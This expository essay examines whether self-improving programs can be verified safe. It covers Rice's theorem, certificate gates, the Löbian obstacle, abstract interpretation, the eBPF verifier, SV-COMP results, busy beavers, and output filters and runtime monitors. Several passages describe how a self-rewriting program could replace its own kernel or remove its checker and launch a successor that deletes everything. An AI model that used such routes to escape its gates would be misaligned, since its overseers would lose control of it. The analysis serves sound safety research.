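
The searcher fails because it must choose from a list the generator wrote, and the only proposal on that list that could be any good depends on the searcher's choice. If the generator also proposed `return 1`, the searcher could choose that and be right. If the searcher didn't have to choose from the list and had determined that the current program scored 0, it could write `return 1` itself.

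The theorem shows that no searcher succeeds with every generator, but a designer can choose both the generator and the searcher. Moser and colleagues point out that the construction fails if the generator cannot take the gate's decisions into account. They consider this a strong restriction, since a generator can learn about the gate by querying it, seeing which proposals it accepts, or reading its comments.

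The searcher stays sound when a self-improving system rewrites its generator, but the system may stop improving. A skeptic can fairly point out that after many rewrites, the program writing the proposals may be nothing like the one the designer chose. A later generator might offer only candidates that a sound searcher has to turn down. The searcher can return "none" for `first_proposal`, for example, and lose a program that was equivalent to `return 1`. Moser and colleagues claim no more than this, and they write that their theorems leave room for useful gates in restricted settings.

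### Does safety survive the next rewrite?

Suppose somebody has shown that the current program is safe. Gumbau Mezquita asks whether any procedure can tell, before the program rewrites itself, whether the next version will be safe too.

He describes rewriting by a rule $R$, a procedure that always finishes and turns the text $x$ of any program into the text $R(x)$ of its next version. "Safe" can be any semantic property, subject to some assumptions:

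- If two programs compute the same thing, their next versions also compute the same thing.
- The program that never answers anything counts as unsafe, and so does its next version.
- At least one safe program has an unsafe next version.

Call a program stable if the rewrite does not change whether it is safe, which means that

$$\varphi_x \text{ is safe} \iff \varphi_{R(x)} \text{ is safe}.$$

His Theorem 7 is that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it is stable. In the proof, the first assumption implies that stability depends only on what a program computes, so it is a semantic property. The program that never answers is stable, because it is unsafe both before and after the rewrite, but the safe program with an unsafe next version is not. Stability is therefore non-trivial, so Rice's theorem applies to it.

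This proof is correct. Gumbau Mezquita then concludes that no algorithm can tell whether a program *known to be safe* will still be safe after its next rewrite, and that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes. He calls these two conclusions the safety–generality dichotomy. He regards a system that has stopped changing in this way as narrow AI, so on his account nobody can certify that a general system will stay safe.

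The conclusion about programs known to be safe does not follow, and it fails on his own example. There, "safe" means that the program gives an answer for every input. The rewriting rule keeps the program's answer for input 0 and makes it run forever on all other inputs, so the next version of any program is unsafe. Somebody who knows that the current program is safe can predict, without reading it, that the next version will not be. The stable programs in this example are exactly the unsafe ones. The undecidable question is whether an arbitrary program is safe today, which Rice's theorem already covers.

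The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose a program replies to every question with the text of some program `p`, and that this reply is always safe. When the next version gets question number $n$, it runs `p` for $n$ steps. It gives a forbidden reply if `p` has finished by then, and otherwise replies as before. The next version is therefore safe exactly when `p` runs forever. Although every starting program here is known to be safe, no procedure can tell in every case whether its next version will be. A designer who wants predictable successors has good reason to avoid this rule.

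### A program that never stops changing

The other half of the dichotomy, that only a system which has stopped changing can be certified to stay safe, also has a counterexample. Suppose the specification is that the program answers every question and never gives a reply from a fixed list of forbidden replies. The list does not include "I don't know". Here is the program:

```
define answer(question):
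    reply = "I don't know"
    if question is in table:
        reply = table[question]
    if reply is in forbidden:
        reply = "I don't know"
    return reply
```

The table starts out empty, and each rewrite adds one entry and changes nothing else. Let the first rewrite add the square of 1, the second the square of 2, and so on forever, and suppose that none of these numbers is forbidden. When someone asks for the square of 7, version 6 returns "I don't know" and version 7 returns "49". Each rewrite therefore changes what the system computes, and the changes never stop.

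Still, we can prove by induction over versions that every version meets the specification. The proof uses an invariant, as in the chess engine, but with rewrites in place of passes through a loop. The invariant is that each version consists of a finite table and the lines above. This is true of version 0, whose table is empty. If it is true of one version, it is true of the next, because the rewrite only adds an entry. Any program of this form meets the specification, because a lookup in a finite table always finishes and the last test replaces any forbidden reply before the program returns it.

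We can finish this proof before version 1 exists, and it covers infinitely many versions without examining them one by one. It doesn't depend on the entries being squares, so if an enemy chose every entry, the program might reply with nonsense but still wouldn't give a forbidden reply.

The example does not contradict Theorem 7, because the theorem assumes a rule that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, and adding entries never does that. Gumbau Mezquita recognizes this exception. He writes that "the impossibility of Theorem 7 simply does not apply" when the rules permit only a small, fixed set of changes, though such rules reduce the system's capacity for self-improvement. This is a large concession, because his dichotomy is about systems that change without restriction, and a designer can restrict how a system changes.

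We can satisfy all of the theorem's assumptions and still keep the guarantee. Suppose we add a trap to the rule, so that if the current program replies "stop" to the question "status?", its next version runs forever on every question. Some safe programs now have unsafe successors. To meet the first assumption, the rule must also build each new version from the old one's replies instead of its text, which it can do by supplying the first square missing from those replies. The theorem now applies, so no procedure can decide for every program whether it is stable. But our program replies "I don't know" to "status?", and no rewrite changes that reply. It therefore never triggers the trap, and the same induction proves that all its versions are safe.

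The induction doesn't need the lookup table, which might seem too narrow an example. The designer can replace the lookup with a call to any program, stop that program after a billion steps, and count a missing reply as "I don't know". Each rewrite may then install completely different code in that place, and the proof still works because it relies only on the step limit and the final test.

As with the chess engine, the proof covers only what the specification mentions, so the replies may be false and may never improve. Restricting rewriting can also limit what the system can learn. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes an AI agent that changes only a small add-on and the software around a frozen base model, with a gate that certifies each change it admits. According to the paper, such gates can only select among behaviors that the frozen model already produces.

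### The gate has to survive as well

In the table example, the same few lines keep every version safe. A more flexible system could allow almost any successor that comes with a safety certificate. Gumbau Mezquita argues that a chain of such certificates, one for each version, never certifies that safety will persist.

They do add up if the specification also protects the gate. Suppose a certificate for a program has to prove two things:

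1. The program itself never calls delete.
2. The program hands over control only to a successor whose certificate the original checker has found valid.

Assume that the first version meets both conditions and that the proof system proves only true statements. The second version can run only if it has a valid certificate, so it meets both conditions too, and so does each later version in turn. Every version that runs is therefore safe, although nobody knows in advance what those versions will be or how many there will be.

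Gumbau Mezquita describes a window of danger in which a new version is already running while the verifier is still checking it. The conditions above close that window because the new version has to wait for the verifier's result before it runs. A system that rewrites itself often might therefore spend much of its time waiting.

Without the second condition, the first would guarantee very little. The second version could itself behave as promised, but remove the checker and start a third version that deletes everything. Calling the checker "fixed" doesn't protect it if the program can rewrite all of its own text. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) proves that a self-rewriting program can replace even its kernel, the part that does the rewriting, in three steps. The program copies the new kernel into its text as inactive data, redirects control to it, and then overwrites the old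 one. The program still works after each step.

A designer can also put the checker where the program cannot reach it. *Self-Modifying Lean Proof Agents with Verifier-Grounded Benchmark Coevolution* (2026) describes an AI agent that rewrites its own methods for proving theorems in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. The agent can change its tools and its workflow, but not the part that runs Lean. Lean alone therefore determines whether the agent has solved a problem, however the agent rewrites itself. This does not establish that each new version of the agent is safe or better than the last.

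Some developers apply the same idea more loosely, one release at a time. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) reports on a system whose developers reran the checkers for its safety invariants at each of six further releases. The original invariants held each time, and one release added new capabilities without needing a new invariant. This resembles the step from one version to the next in an induction, but the developers have to repeat the check for every release, because six successes do not prove that the seventh release will pass.

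Gumbau Mezquita also argues against gates by building on Yampolskiy's regress of verifiers. He reasons that an AI system supervising another must be as general as the system it supervises, so it will also rewrite itself and need its own supervisor, without end. He adds that a weaker supervisor would miss violations. The regress is a serious problem for plans in which AI systems oversee each other, but it does not apply to a small, fixed checker of certificates. His argument about weaker supervisors assumes that they judge a program by its behavior on a limited set of inputs, but a proof can cover every input, as the one about the chess engine did.

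The checker does have to be correct, and a small checker can still have bugs. Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte (2026), in *Keel*, found 13 bugs in a proof checker designed for Linux, which decides whether small programs from users may run in the core of the operating system. They could make the checker accept any unsafe program by forging certificates. They wrote a replacement and proved it correct.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

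So far the designer has done the induction from outside the system. It would be convenient if the system could do it too, and verify that everything it will ever become is safe. But a system that tries this runs into a different problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft.

Suppose a system acts only when a proof system $T$ proves that the action is safe, and it is considering building a successor that follows the same rule with the same $T$. The system would like to argue that its successor's actions will be safe because the successor will act only when $T$ proves that the action is safe, and what $T$ proves is true. But it has to carry out this argument in $T$, and as we saw with `spite`, $T$ cannot prove that everything it proves is true.

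This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Write $\Box_T \varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". If $T$ is strong enough for elementary arithmetic, then

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box_T \varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) says that a proof system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true" only when it can already prove the statement itself.

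A short proof uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which states that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose $T$ proves "if $T$ proves $\varphi$, then $\varphi$". If we add "not $\varphi$" to $T$ as a new axiom, the enlarged system can prove that $T$ does not prove $\varphi$. The enlarged system is inconsistent exactly when $T$ proves $\varphi$, so it has in effect proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it must be inconsistent, and so $T$ proves $\varphi$.

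For example, suppose $T$ could prove that its proofs about delete are always right. This would cover any proof about a program that calls delete immediately. By Löb's theorem, $T$ would then prove that this program never calls delete, which is false.

The system with the certificates can be specified in two ways. The first uses the conditions listed earlier, which concern one program at a time: it doesn't call delete, and it runs the checker before it hands over control. Proving these conditions takes ordinary reasoning about the program's text, and $T$ doesn't have to prove its own soundness. The current version runs the checker and acts on the result. The designer, not the program, believes that $T$ proves only true statements and concludes that all the versions are safe. With this specification, a fixed checker avoids the obstacle.

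Suppose instead that each certificate has to prove "neither this program nor any of its descendants will ever call delete". If the program will start any successor that has a valid certificate, proving this requires proving that valid certificates are always right. $T$ can't prove that, so the gate would have to reject even an exact copy of the running system.

The table program avoids the problem differently, because a few lines that never change keep every version safe, whatever anyone has proved about the entries. $T$ can therefore prove by induction that all the versions are safe, without assuming anything about its own reliability. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) mentions a similar approach, which is to restrict the parts of its source code that a machine may rewrite.

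Researchers have also tried to remove the obstacle instead of working around it. One approach is to give each successor a weaker proof system, since a stronger system can often prove that a weaker one is reliable. Each generation then reasons less well than its parent, and the chain of successors eventually ends. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) proposes logics of knowledge and belief in which Löb's theorem cannot be derived. The agents these logics describe need strong evidence for each belief and have no general confidence in their own beliefs, so they still lack the blanket trust that the original argument required.

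Creighton (2019), in *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI*, describes a third approach, called model polymorphism, that DeepMind safety researcher Ramana Kumar worked on with his colleagues. A system has to prove that an action is safe for some number of further steps, but the number is hidden from the proof system. Kumar's team tried to work out all the details for simple agents in a toy world using a proof-checking program, which he called a massive undertaking. The team built much of the groundwork and gained a better idea of what a full proof would require.

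The obstacle may also matter less for systems that don't reason by formal proof. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that choose whatever has the highest expected value.

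For a system that does rely on proofs, the obstacle returns when it tries to change the checker. Some changes are harmless. If the system finds a faster checker, it can try to prove that the new one accepts a program only when a proof in $T$ exists. That is an ordinary statement about how software works, and people already prove such statements. For example, Cai and colleagues proved the correctness of a checker that is 1.3 times as fast as the one it replaces.

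A self-rewriting program that switched to a stronger proof system could approve successors that its old checker has to reject for lack of a proof. But the program would first have to prove in the old system that the new one is reliable, and the old system cannot prove even its own reliability. So the program must either keep the proof system it started with or rely on someone outside it to decide that the new one deserves trust.

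## How do tools analyze working programs when no tool can analyze all programs?

A gate that checks certificates does not find the proofs itself. For many common properties, such as accessing only permitted memory or eventually finishing, software can find the proof without human help. Like every sound analyzer that always finishes, these tools fail to approve some correct programs.

### Following many values at once

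A test run follows one value of each variable. An analyzer can instead follow a whole range of values together, provided that the range includes every value that can really occur. Patrick and Radhia Cousot named this method abstract interpretation in 1977. Here is a loop that clears a table with ten slots, numbered 0 to 9:

```
i = 0
while i < 10:
    table[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

The specification requires that the program never write outside the table. The analyzer keeps an interval for the value of `i` each time the program reaches the test `i < 10`.

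1. The program first arrives with `i` equal to 0, so the interval is [0, 0].
2. The value 0 passes the test, the body adds 1, and the program comes back with `i` equal to 1. The analyzer merges this with what it had and gets [0, 1].
3. The next pass turns [0, 1] into [1, 2], and merging gives [0, 2].
4. The interval keeps growing until it is [0, 10]. Only [0, 9] passes the test, the body turns that into [1, 10], and merging gives [0, 10] again. Nothing has changed, so the analyzer stops.

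The final interval is an invariant, like the one for the chess engine, but a tool found it. The write comes after the test, when `i` is in [0, 9], so every write lands inside the table.

If the limit were a billion instead of ten, this procedure would take a billion rounds, and with no limit it might never stop. So when the upper end has risen a few times in a row, the analyzer replaces it with infinity and checks whether [0, ∞) is stable. This interval is stable because the test still lets through only [0, 9] and the body still produces [1, 10]. One more pass then shrinks the interval to [0, 10]. Jumping to infinity ensures that the analysis finishes, but sometimes the resulting range is too wide to be useful and the tool cannot narrow it enough.

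Even without a loop, the analyzer can lose information that it needs. Suppose `x` is a whole number from 0 to 9:

```
y = 9 - x
table[x + y] = 0
```

The sum is always 9, so the write is safe. But the analyzer tracks only the separate ranges of `x` and `y`, both [0, 9], so it computes a range of [0, 18] for the sum. It cannot rule out slot 18, so it reports "unknown". An analyzer that also tracked the relation $x + y = 9$ could verify the program, but it would need more computation.

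### A quantity that keeps falling

An invariant describes the values that a loop can produce, but it does not establish that the loop ends. For that, a tool can look for a whole number that never drops below zero and falls on every pass. In the table example, $10 - i$ will do. The quantity is less obvious here, where `x` and `y` are whole numbers:

```
while x > 0 and y > 0:
    if next_input() == 1:
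        x = x - 1
        y = y + 5
    else:
        y = y - 1
```

Each pass through the loop lowers $6x + y$ by 1, even though neither `x` nor `y` falls every time. The first branch subtracts 6 from the sum and adds 5, and the second subtracts 1. If `x` starts at 3 and `y` at 4, the sum starts at 22, so the loop runs at most 22 times, whatever the inputs are. This assumes only that `next_input` always returns.

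If `y = y + 5` is changed to `y = next_input()`, the new `y` can be as large as the user likes, so no fixed multiple of `x` can offset it. Byron Cook, Andreas Podelski and Andrey Rybalchenko describe how to handle such loops in *Proving Program Termination* (2011). Their tool Terminator, which came out of Microsoft Research and was used by Microsoft on Windows device drivers, tries to show that over any stretch of consecutive passes, at least one of a short list of quantities ends lower than it began. In the changed loop, `x` ends lower if the first branch ran at all, because nothing raises `x`. Otherwise, `y` ends lower.

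Checking single passes is not enough, because a loop could move 1 from `x` to `y` and then move it back, forever. Each pass would lower one of the two variables, but after every two passes both would have their original values again.

Sometimes nobody can find a suitable quantity:

```
while n > 1:
    if n is even:
        n = n / 2
    else:
        n = 3 * n + 1
```

The Collatz conjecture, which dates from the 1930s, is that this loop ends for every positive whole number `n`. It has ended for every number anyone has tried, but no one has proved the conjecture. A termination prover returns "unknown" for this loop.

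### A gate inside Linux

One such analyzer screens programs on a very large number of computers. Linux lets users add small programs, written in a format called eBPF, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A faulty one could crash the machine or expose its memory, so a part of the kernel called the eBPF verifier examines each program when somebody loads it, as Cai and colleagues explain. The verifier must establish that the program uses memory safely and finishes on all inputs. Only then does the kernel translate the program for the processor and attach it.

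The verifier works through the program one instruction at a time and explores every path, according to *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026). For each value, it tries to prove that the program uses it safely, for example that an address stays within a network packet. If a check fails, the kernel refuses the program and returns a log. The error message names the instruction where the proof was needed, but the proof may have been lost at a much earlier instruction, so programmers often have to work out the cause by hand.

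The paper's example of an unnecessary rejection is a two-line program that reads a number from its input, adds 1 and returns the last bit. The source code is correct, but when the compiler doesn't optimize it, the verifier treats an address as an ordinary number and reports an invalid memory access. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) adds that many eBPF programs pass only at one particular optimization level, because the verifier relies on code having the form that this level produces.

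The verifier can also reject a safe program because of a branch that can never run. It keeps two approximations of a number, a range and a record of which of its bits are known. Suppose the range on some branch is 5 to 7, while the known bits make the number a multiple of 4. No number fits both, so the program can never take that branch. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (2026) reports five safe programs that the standard verifier rejected because it kept exploring branches like this. A version that compares the two approximations accepted all five. The two versions gave identical verdicts on 5,563 other test configurations, so the change helped only those five programs in the tests. The other configurations included 1,514 programs that a verifier ought to reject, which is good evidence that the change let in nothing dangerous.

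The Rex paper examines 72 changes that programmers made to three widely used eBPF projects, Cilium, Aya and Katran, to get past the verifier. The original program was safe in all 72 cases. The most common change, made in 27 cases, was to split a program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits into smaller ones. The developers of BMC, a program that speeds up the Memcached caching system, had to split it into seven. Other programmers simplified their code or replaced part of it with hand-written machine instructions.

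Rice's theorem explains why rewriting a rejected program can help. Suppose a gate for a general programming language always finishes, accepts some programs and rejects others. If its verdict depended only on what a program computes, the gate would decide a non-trivial semantic property, which is impossible. So the gate must accept some program and reject another that computes exactly the same thing. A programmer whose program fails can look for an equivalent that passes, although the theorem does not guarantee that every safe program has one.

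The verifier has also become more permissive. Early versions rejected every program longer than 4,096 instructions. They also rejected every loop, so programmers copied out the body of a loop once for each pass. In 2019, Linux 5.2 raised the limit to a million instructions for privileged users, and Linux 5.3 accepted loops that the verifier could follow to their last pass. The verifier still stops after examining a million instructions, so it can reject a long loop that obviously ends.

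A newer approach lets the programmer supply the missing argument. Cai and colleagues report that two projects that attach proofs to eBPF programs, in the manner of Necula's proof-carrying code, have enabled the kernel to accept thousands of safe programs it used to reject. The kernel's safety then also depends on a proof checker. Another option is to write the programs in Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors, but the kernel's safety then depends on the software that supports Rust programs while they run.

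### How much the best tools can settle

eBPF programs are usually small, and their authors write them with the verifier in mind. An annual competition, SV-COMP, tests analyzers on C programs whose authors mostly did not. Beyer and Strejček (2026), in *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB (Report on SV-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest round, which had 36,402 tasks in C. Each task is a program with a property, and the tool may answer that the program has the property, that it lacks it, or that the tool does not know. A tool gets 15 minutes of processor time and 15 gigabytes of memory per task.

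The scoring favors cautious tools. A tool earns 2 points for a correct proof and loses 32 for approving a faulty program, so one such mistake cancels sixteen correct proofs. It earns 1 point for finding a real bug and loses 16 for a false alarm. For many kinds of task, the tool must also produce a certificate, which the organizers call a witness, and a second tool must confirm it.

| Category | Tasks | Winner | Solved | Not solved |
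|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never calls a given function | 14,375 | CPAchecker | 56% | 44% |
| Memory safety | 4,145 | Symbiotic | 92% | 8% |
| Programs with parallel parts | 3,124 | Deagle | 80% | 20% |
| No arithmetic overflow | 8,218 | UParalizer | 82% | 18% |
| Always finishes | 2,146 | PROTON | 83% | 17% |
| Code from larger software systems | 4,394 | Mopsa | 44% | 56% |
| All C tasks | 36,402 | UAutomizer | 45% | 55% |

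The first category covers the same kind of property as "never calls delete", and the best tool answered a little over half of its tasks. Termination, the original undecidable problem, comes out better, but the percentages reflect which programs people contributed as much as how hard a property is. For example, SV-COMP (2026) lists 3,271 of the memory safety tasks under one collection, Juliet, on which CPAchecker earned every available point. The category closest to working software includes Linux device drivers and common command-line tools, and its winner solved fewer than half of the tasks.

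The overall winner did not solve the most tasks, because the score gives the main categories equal weight. CPAchecker came second but solved 21,632 tasks, or 59 percent. Approvals matter most for a gate. About 14,000 of CPAchecker's correct answers were proofs that a program had the required property, and it made no wrong proofs. UAutomizer and Symbiotic each made three wrong proofs.

A task that one tool cannot solve may be easy for another. In Hardness, a group that contains nearly half of the tasks in the first category, CPAchecker scored 8,628 out of a possible 13,578, while UAutomizer scored 664. An unsolved task is therefore weak evidence that a program is inherently hard. The tool may have run out of time, or it may have tracked the wrong kind of information, as the interval analyzer did with $x + y$. In some cases the tool gave the right answer, but no second tool confirmed the witness.

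### Are hard programs rare?

People choose the tasks for a competition, so the results are weak evidence of how common hard programs are in general. One way to avoid this problem is to count all programs, as Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) do for Turing machines in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. It is always in one of a fixed number of states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table lists what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. In their version the tape has a left end, where the machine starts, and a machine that moves left from there falls off and stops working.

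Hamkins and Miasnikov's simple analyzer runs a machine with $n$ states for at most $n$ steps. If the machine halts or its head falls off the tape before any state repeats, the analyzer can tell whether the machine halts. Otherwise it answers "unknown". Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that the share of machines this analyzer settles approaches 100 percent as $n$ grows.

The proof works because a machine with enough states will usually fall off the end of its tape before it repeats a state. Each time machines that have behaved alike so far enter a new state, half of them move left next and half move right, so the first steps resemble a series of coin tosses. Half of all machines fall off on their first step, and among large machines, about five eighths have fallen off after three steps. George Pólya proved in 1921 that a walk directed by coin tosses will eventually return to its starting point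 with probability 1, so it will also step off the end.

If the tape is endless in both directions, nothing can fall off and the proof fails. Hamkins and Miasnikov call this unsatisfactory and leave it open whether the result holds for such machines. They can prove only a much weaker statement that covers both kinds of tape. A machine whose table never mentions the halt state cannot halt, and one can check this by reading the table. The table has $2n$ entries, each of which avoids the halt state with probability $n/(n+1)$, so the share of such machines is

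$$\left(\frac{n}{n+1}\right)^{2n} \to \frac{1}{e^2} \approx 13.5\%.$$

How programs are counted also matters. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set almost decidable if a procedure can settle membership for nearly all numbers, meaning that the share of exceptions among the first $N$ numbers shrinks to zero as $N$ grows. But Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that any set of numbers can be recoded to take up whatever share one likes, without becoming easier or harder to decide. They also imagine counting every text as a C++ program, even if errors prevent it from running. Almost all programs would then do nothing, and the interesting ones would make up a vanishing share.

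The theorem is correct, but it helps little in checking useful programs, because nearly all the programs the analyzer gives a definite answer for are broken.

### All the machines with five states

For small machines with a tape that is endless in both directions, people have worked through the hard cases one by one. To find the busy beaver for a given number of states, they have to settle whether each machine with that many states halts. In 1990 the mathematician Allen Brady predicted that nobody would ever prove the answer for five states. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved it in 2024 with the proof-checking program Coq.

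There are almost 17 trillion five-state machines. Many differ only in the names of their states or in parts of the table that are never used, and removing these duplicates leaves 181,385,789. The collaboration then ran a series of analyzers on them. Each analyzer returns "halts", "does not halt" or "unknown", and the machines marked "unknown" go to the next analyzer.

- A check for loops settled 175,373,810 machines, about 97 percent. It recognizes machines that halt soon, machines that return to an earlier configuration, and machines that repeat a pattern while drifting along the tape.
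- A second analyzer settled another 6,005,142.
- That left 6,837 machines. Of these, 183 halted after a long run, and further analyzers and a reduction to cases already solved took care of all but 13.
- People had to write a separate proof for each of the last 13.

All of these analyzers except the loop check use abstract interpretation. Each searches for a set of configurations that includes the starting one but no halting ones, and that the machine can never leave. If such a set exists, the machine runs forever. The set may contain many configurations that never occur, just as [0, 10] would still be a correct interval if the program skipped some of the numbers.

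The last 13 machines were hard to analyze even though each has a table of only ten entries. One of them runs for more than $5 \times 10^{51}$ steps before it enters a loop, and the proof for another takes nearly 7,000 lines of Coq. But such machines are rare, about one in 14 million, and every five-state machine has been proved either to halt or to run forever.

With six states, this is no longer guaranteed. In June 2024 the collaboration found a six-state machine, now called Antihydra, whose halting depends on a question much like the Collatz conjecture. The question concerns a sequence that starts at 8. An even number n is followed by 3n/2 and an odd n by (3n − 1)/2, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. Antihydra halts if the count of odd numbers in this sequence ever exceeds twice the count of even ones.

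Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often. Blanchard and colleagues roughly estimate the chance that Antihydra ever halts as a decimal with more than 224 million zeros before the first nonzero digit. But nobody can prove that it runs forever, and mathematicians have not found an approach that works on problems of this type. A gate that requires proof therefore has to reject Antihydra. A designer could accept the estimate instead, but Blanchard and colleagues mention that a poor probability model can make halting look certain for machines that provably never halt.

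bbchallenge's enumeration for six states contains about 33 billion machines. Its regularly updated page, *BB(6)*, listed 608 unsettled machines on 30 October 2026, counting equivalent machines as one. An earlier version gave 1,314 for January. Without grouping, the October figure is 1,303, or about one machine in 25 million. AI systems have helped with a substantial part of the recent progress. For more than twenty of the remaining machines, as for Antihydra, halting depends on a Collatz-like question, so the list may never become empty.

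### Does size make a program unpredictable?

A very small size can guarantee that a program is predictable. For every Turing machine with two symbols and at most five states, researchers have proved whether it halts when started on a blank tape. With six or more states, size no longer provides this guarantee. The busy beaver machines are tiny compared with an eBPF program of several thousand instructions, yet the Linux verifier may approve such a program in a moment.

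Size does limit how hard the worst case can be, because machines with more states can encode harder questions. Blanchard and colleagues cite a 25-state machine that, like the earlier program `search`, halts only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. They also cite a 748-state machine that halts only if the standard axioms of mathematics contradict each other. If those axioms are consistent, this machine runs forever, but by Gödel's theorem they cannot prove that it does.

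The two kinds of count are poor evidence that a self-improving system will rarely meet hard programs, because a search for better programs does not pick at random. Nearly all the machines whose halting Hamkins and Miasnikov can decide fall off the tape after a few steps. A search would discard those at once because they accomplish nothing, so the high share of easy cases does not show how many of the programs it keeps would be easy.

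The hunt for busy beavers is also a search, but it selects the machines that run longest before they halt, and long runs make a machine hard to tell apart from one that never halts. A search for a better chess engine or a faster sorting method doesn't select for long runs. It also doesn't select against unpredictable programs unless its designer builds that in. If a program like Antihydra happened to score well, a search based only on scores would keep it. Nobody has precisely defined the set of programs that people or search procedures actually produce, so no theorem establishes how often this would happen.

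Programmers who work with eBPF do not need such a theorem. The kernel will not run a program unless the verifier accepts it, so they keep rewriting the program until it does. An automated search could work the same way, submitting a candidate to the verifier and trying another version if it is rejected. The search would waste more attempts if hard programs were more common, but any program it got accepted would still be safe as long as the verifier is sound.

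## Can a property be imposed on a program whose behavior cannot be predicted?

When no analyzer can approve a program, a designer can still run an altered version of it. For example, `search` calls delete if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and nobody can currently prove that it will never call delete. But if an editor replaces its last line, the call to delete, with `stop`, the new program never calls delete, whether or not the conjecture is true. If the conjecture is true, the edit doesn't change the program's behavior, because the program never reaches that line.

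The editor did not have to settle the conjecture. The same approach works on programs that nobody understands at all.

### Filtering the output

Suppose `P` is an unknown program that takes a chess position and returns a move. It might be a superb engine, or it might cheat. Assume that it can only compute and return an answer, and that the game is not over, so at least one legal move exists. We can put `P` inside this program:

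```
define wrapped(position):
    move = P(position)
    if move is in legal_moves(position):
        return move
    return first of legal_moves(position)
```

Two facts about `wrapped` are easy to prove:

1. It never returns an illegal move. One of its return lines runs only after the move has passed the test, and the other returns a move from the list of legal ones.
2. If `P` never returns an illegal move, `wrapped` computes the same function as `P`. Whenever `P` returns a move, the move passes the test and `wrapped` returns it. If `P` runs forever on some position, so does `wrapped`.

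Neither proof uses anything about `P`. They work for any check that always finishes and any default answer that passes the check.

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every `P` whether it ever returns an illegal move. Adding the filter doesn't change this. `wrapped` computes the same function as `P` exactly when `P` always plays legally, so a procedure that could always determine whether the two are equivalent would also decide whether `P` ever plays illegally. No general method can therefore determine in advance whether the filter will ever replace a move.

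A diagonal program defeats a predictor by doing the opposite of the prediction. It cannot defeat the filter this way, because the filter makes no prediction and checks `P`'s answer after `P` has produced it. The same proof of legality works for every `P`, so a gate that requires certificates can accept `wrapped` even if it would have to reject `P` on its own.

Melo and colleagues propose this construction for neural networks. A judge function checks each output, and if it rejects one, the system returns a stand-in that the judge accepts. In their example, a network outputs a confidence rating for whether a picture shows a cat. People want to read the rating as a probability, but the network might return 1.7. Changing any rating above 1 to 1 and any rating below 0 to 0 fixes this and leaves the other ratings unchanged. Running the judge on every output takes extra time, and the stand-ins may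 make the network less accurate. Melo and colleagues also note that someone could use the same construction to build a provably misaligned model, because it enforces whatever the judge function requires.

They apply the filter only to models that are guaranteed to halt. `wrapped` doesn't need this guarantee, because the property concerns only the moves it returns. If `P` runs forever, `wrapped` returns no move, so it doesn't return an illegal one. A designer who wants a move every time must also limit the running time.

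### Limiting the running time

```
define timed(position):
    run P on position for at most 1,000,000 steps
    if P has returned a legal move:
        return that move
    return first of legal_moves(position)
```

`timed` always returns a legal move. If `P` always finds one within a million steps, `timed` plays exactly as `P` does. But if `P` needs two million steps to find a brilliant move, `timed` will miss it. The step counter forces the program to answer within a million steps, which is a stronger requirement than answering eventually.

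It would be better to have a tool that made every program finish and left alone those that already do, however long they take. No such tool can exist. Suppose `fix` took any program and returned one that always finishes, and suppose that this new program computed the same function as the original whenever the original always finished. Number all the programs, treat their outputs as numbers, and write:

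```
define beyond(n):
    return 1 + (output of fix(program n) on input n)
```

`beyond` always finishes, because `fix` and every program it returns always finish. `beyond` is a program, so it has some number `k`. Since `beyond` always finishes, `fix(program k)` must compute the same function as `beyond`. On input `k`, `beyond` would then return 1 more than its own output, which is impossible.

A designer therefore has to pick a limit and accept that it will cut off some programs that would have finished. When an agent calls a language model in a loop, as in the example from Melo and colleagues, the limit has to apply to the whole loop, because the loop can run forever even if each call is limited. The judge also has to apply to the whole loop, because a judge defined for a single reply doesn't cover what the agent does over many calls.

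They also suggest a utility function that penalizes the system for running too long, with a penalty larger than any reward it could earn. The penalty is a weaker safeguard than a counter because it works only if the system responds to it as intended.

### Watching a program as it runs

The chess program does nothing but return an answer. Other programs send messages or erase files along the way, so a filter on their final output would come too late. A monitor instead checks each action before it happens. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, studied monitors that stop a program when its next step would break a rule. One of his rules is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file:

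```
has_read = false
before each action of P:
    if the action is "send" and has_read:
        stop P
    if the action is "read file":
        has_read = true
```

The monitor has to remember only one fact about the past, and it never interferes with a program that obeys the rule.

A monitor like this sees a single run of the program, and only the part that has already happened. Schneider shows that it can therefore enforce a rule only under three conditions:

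- The rule judges each run by itself, without comparing it to other runs that the program might have made.
- If a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can make up for it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow a violation in the hope that a later step will put it right.
- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

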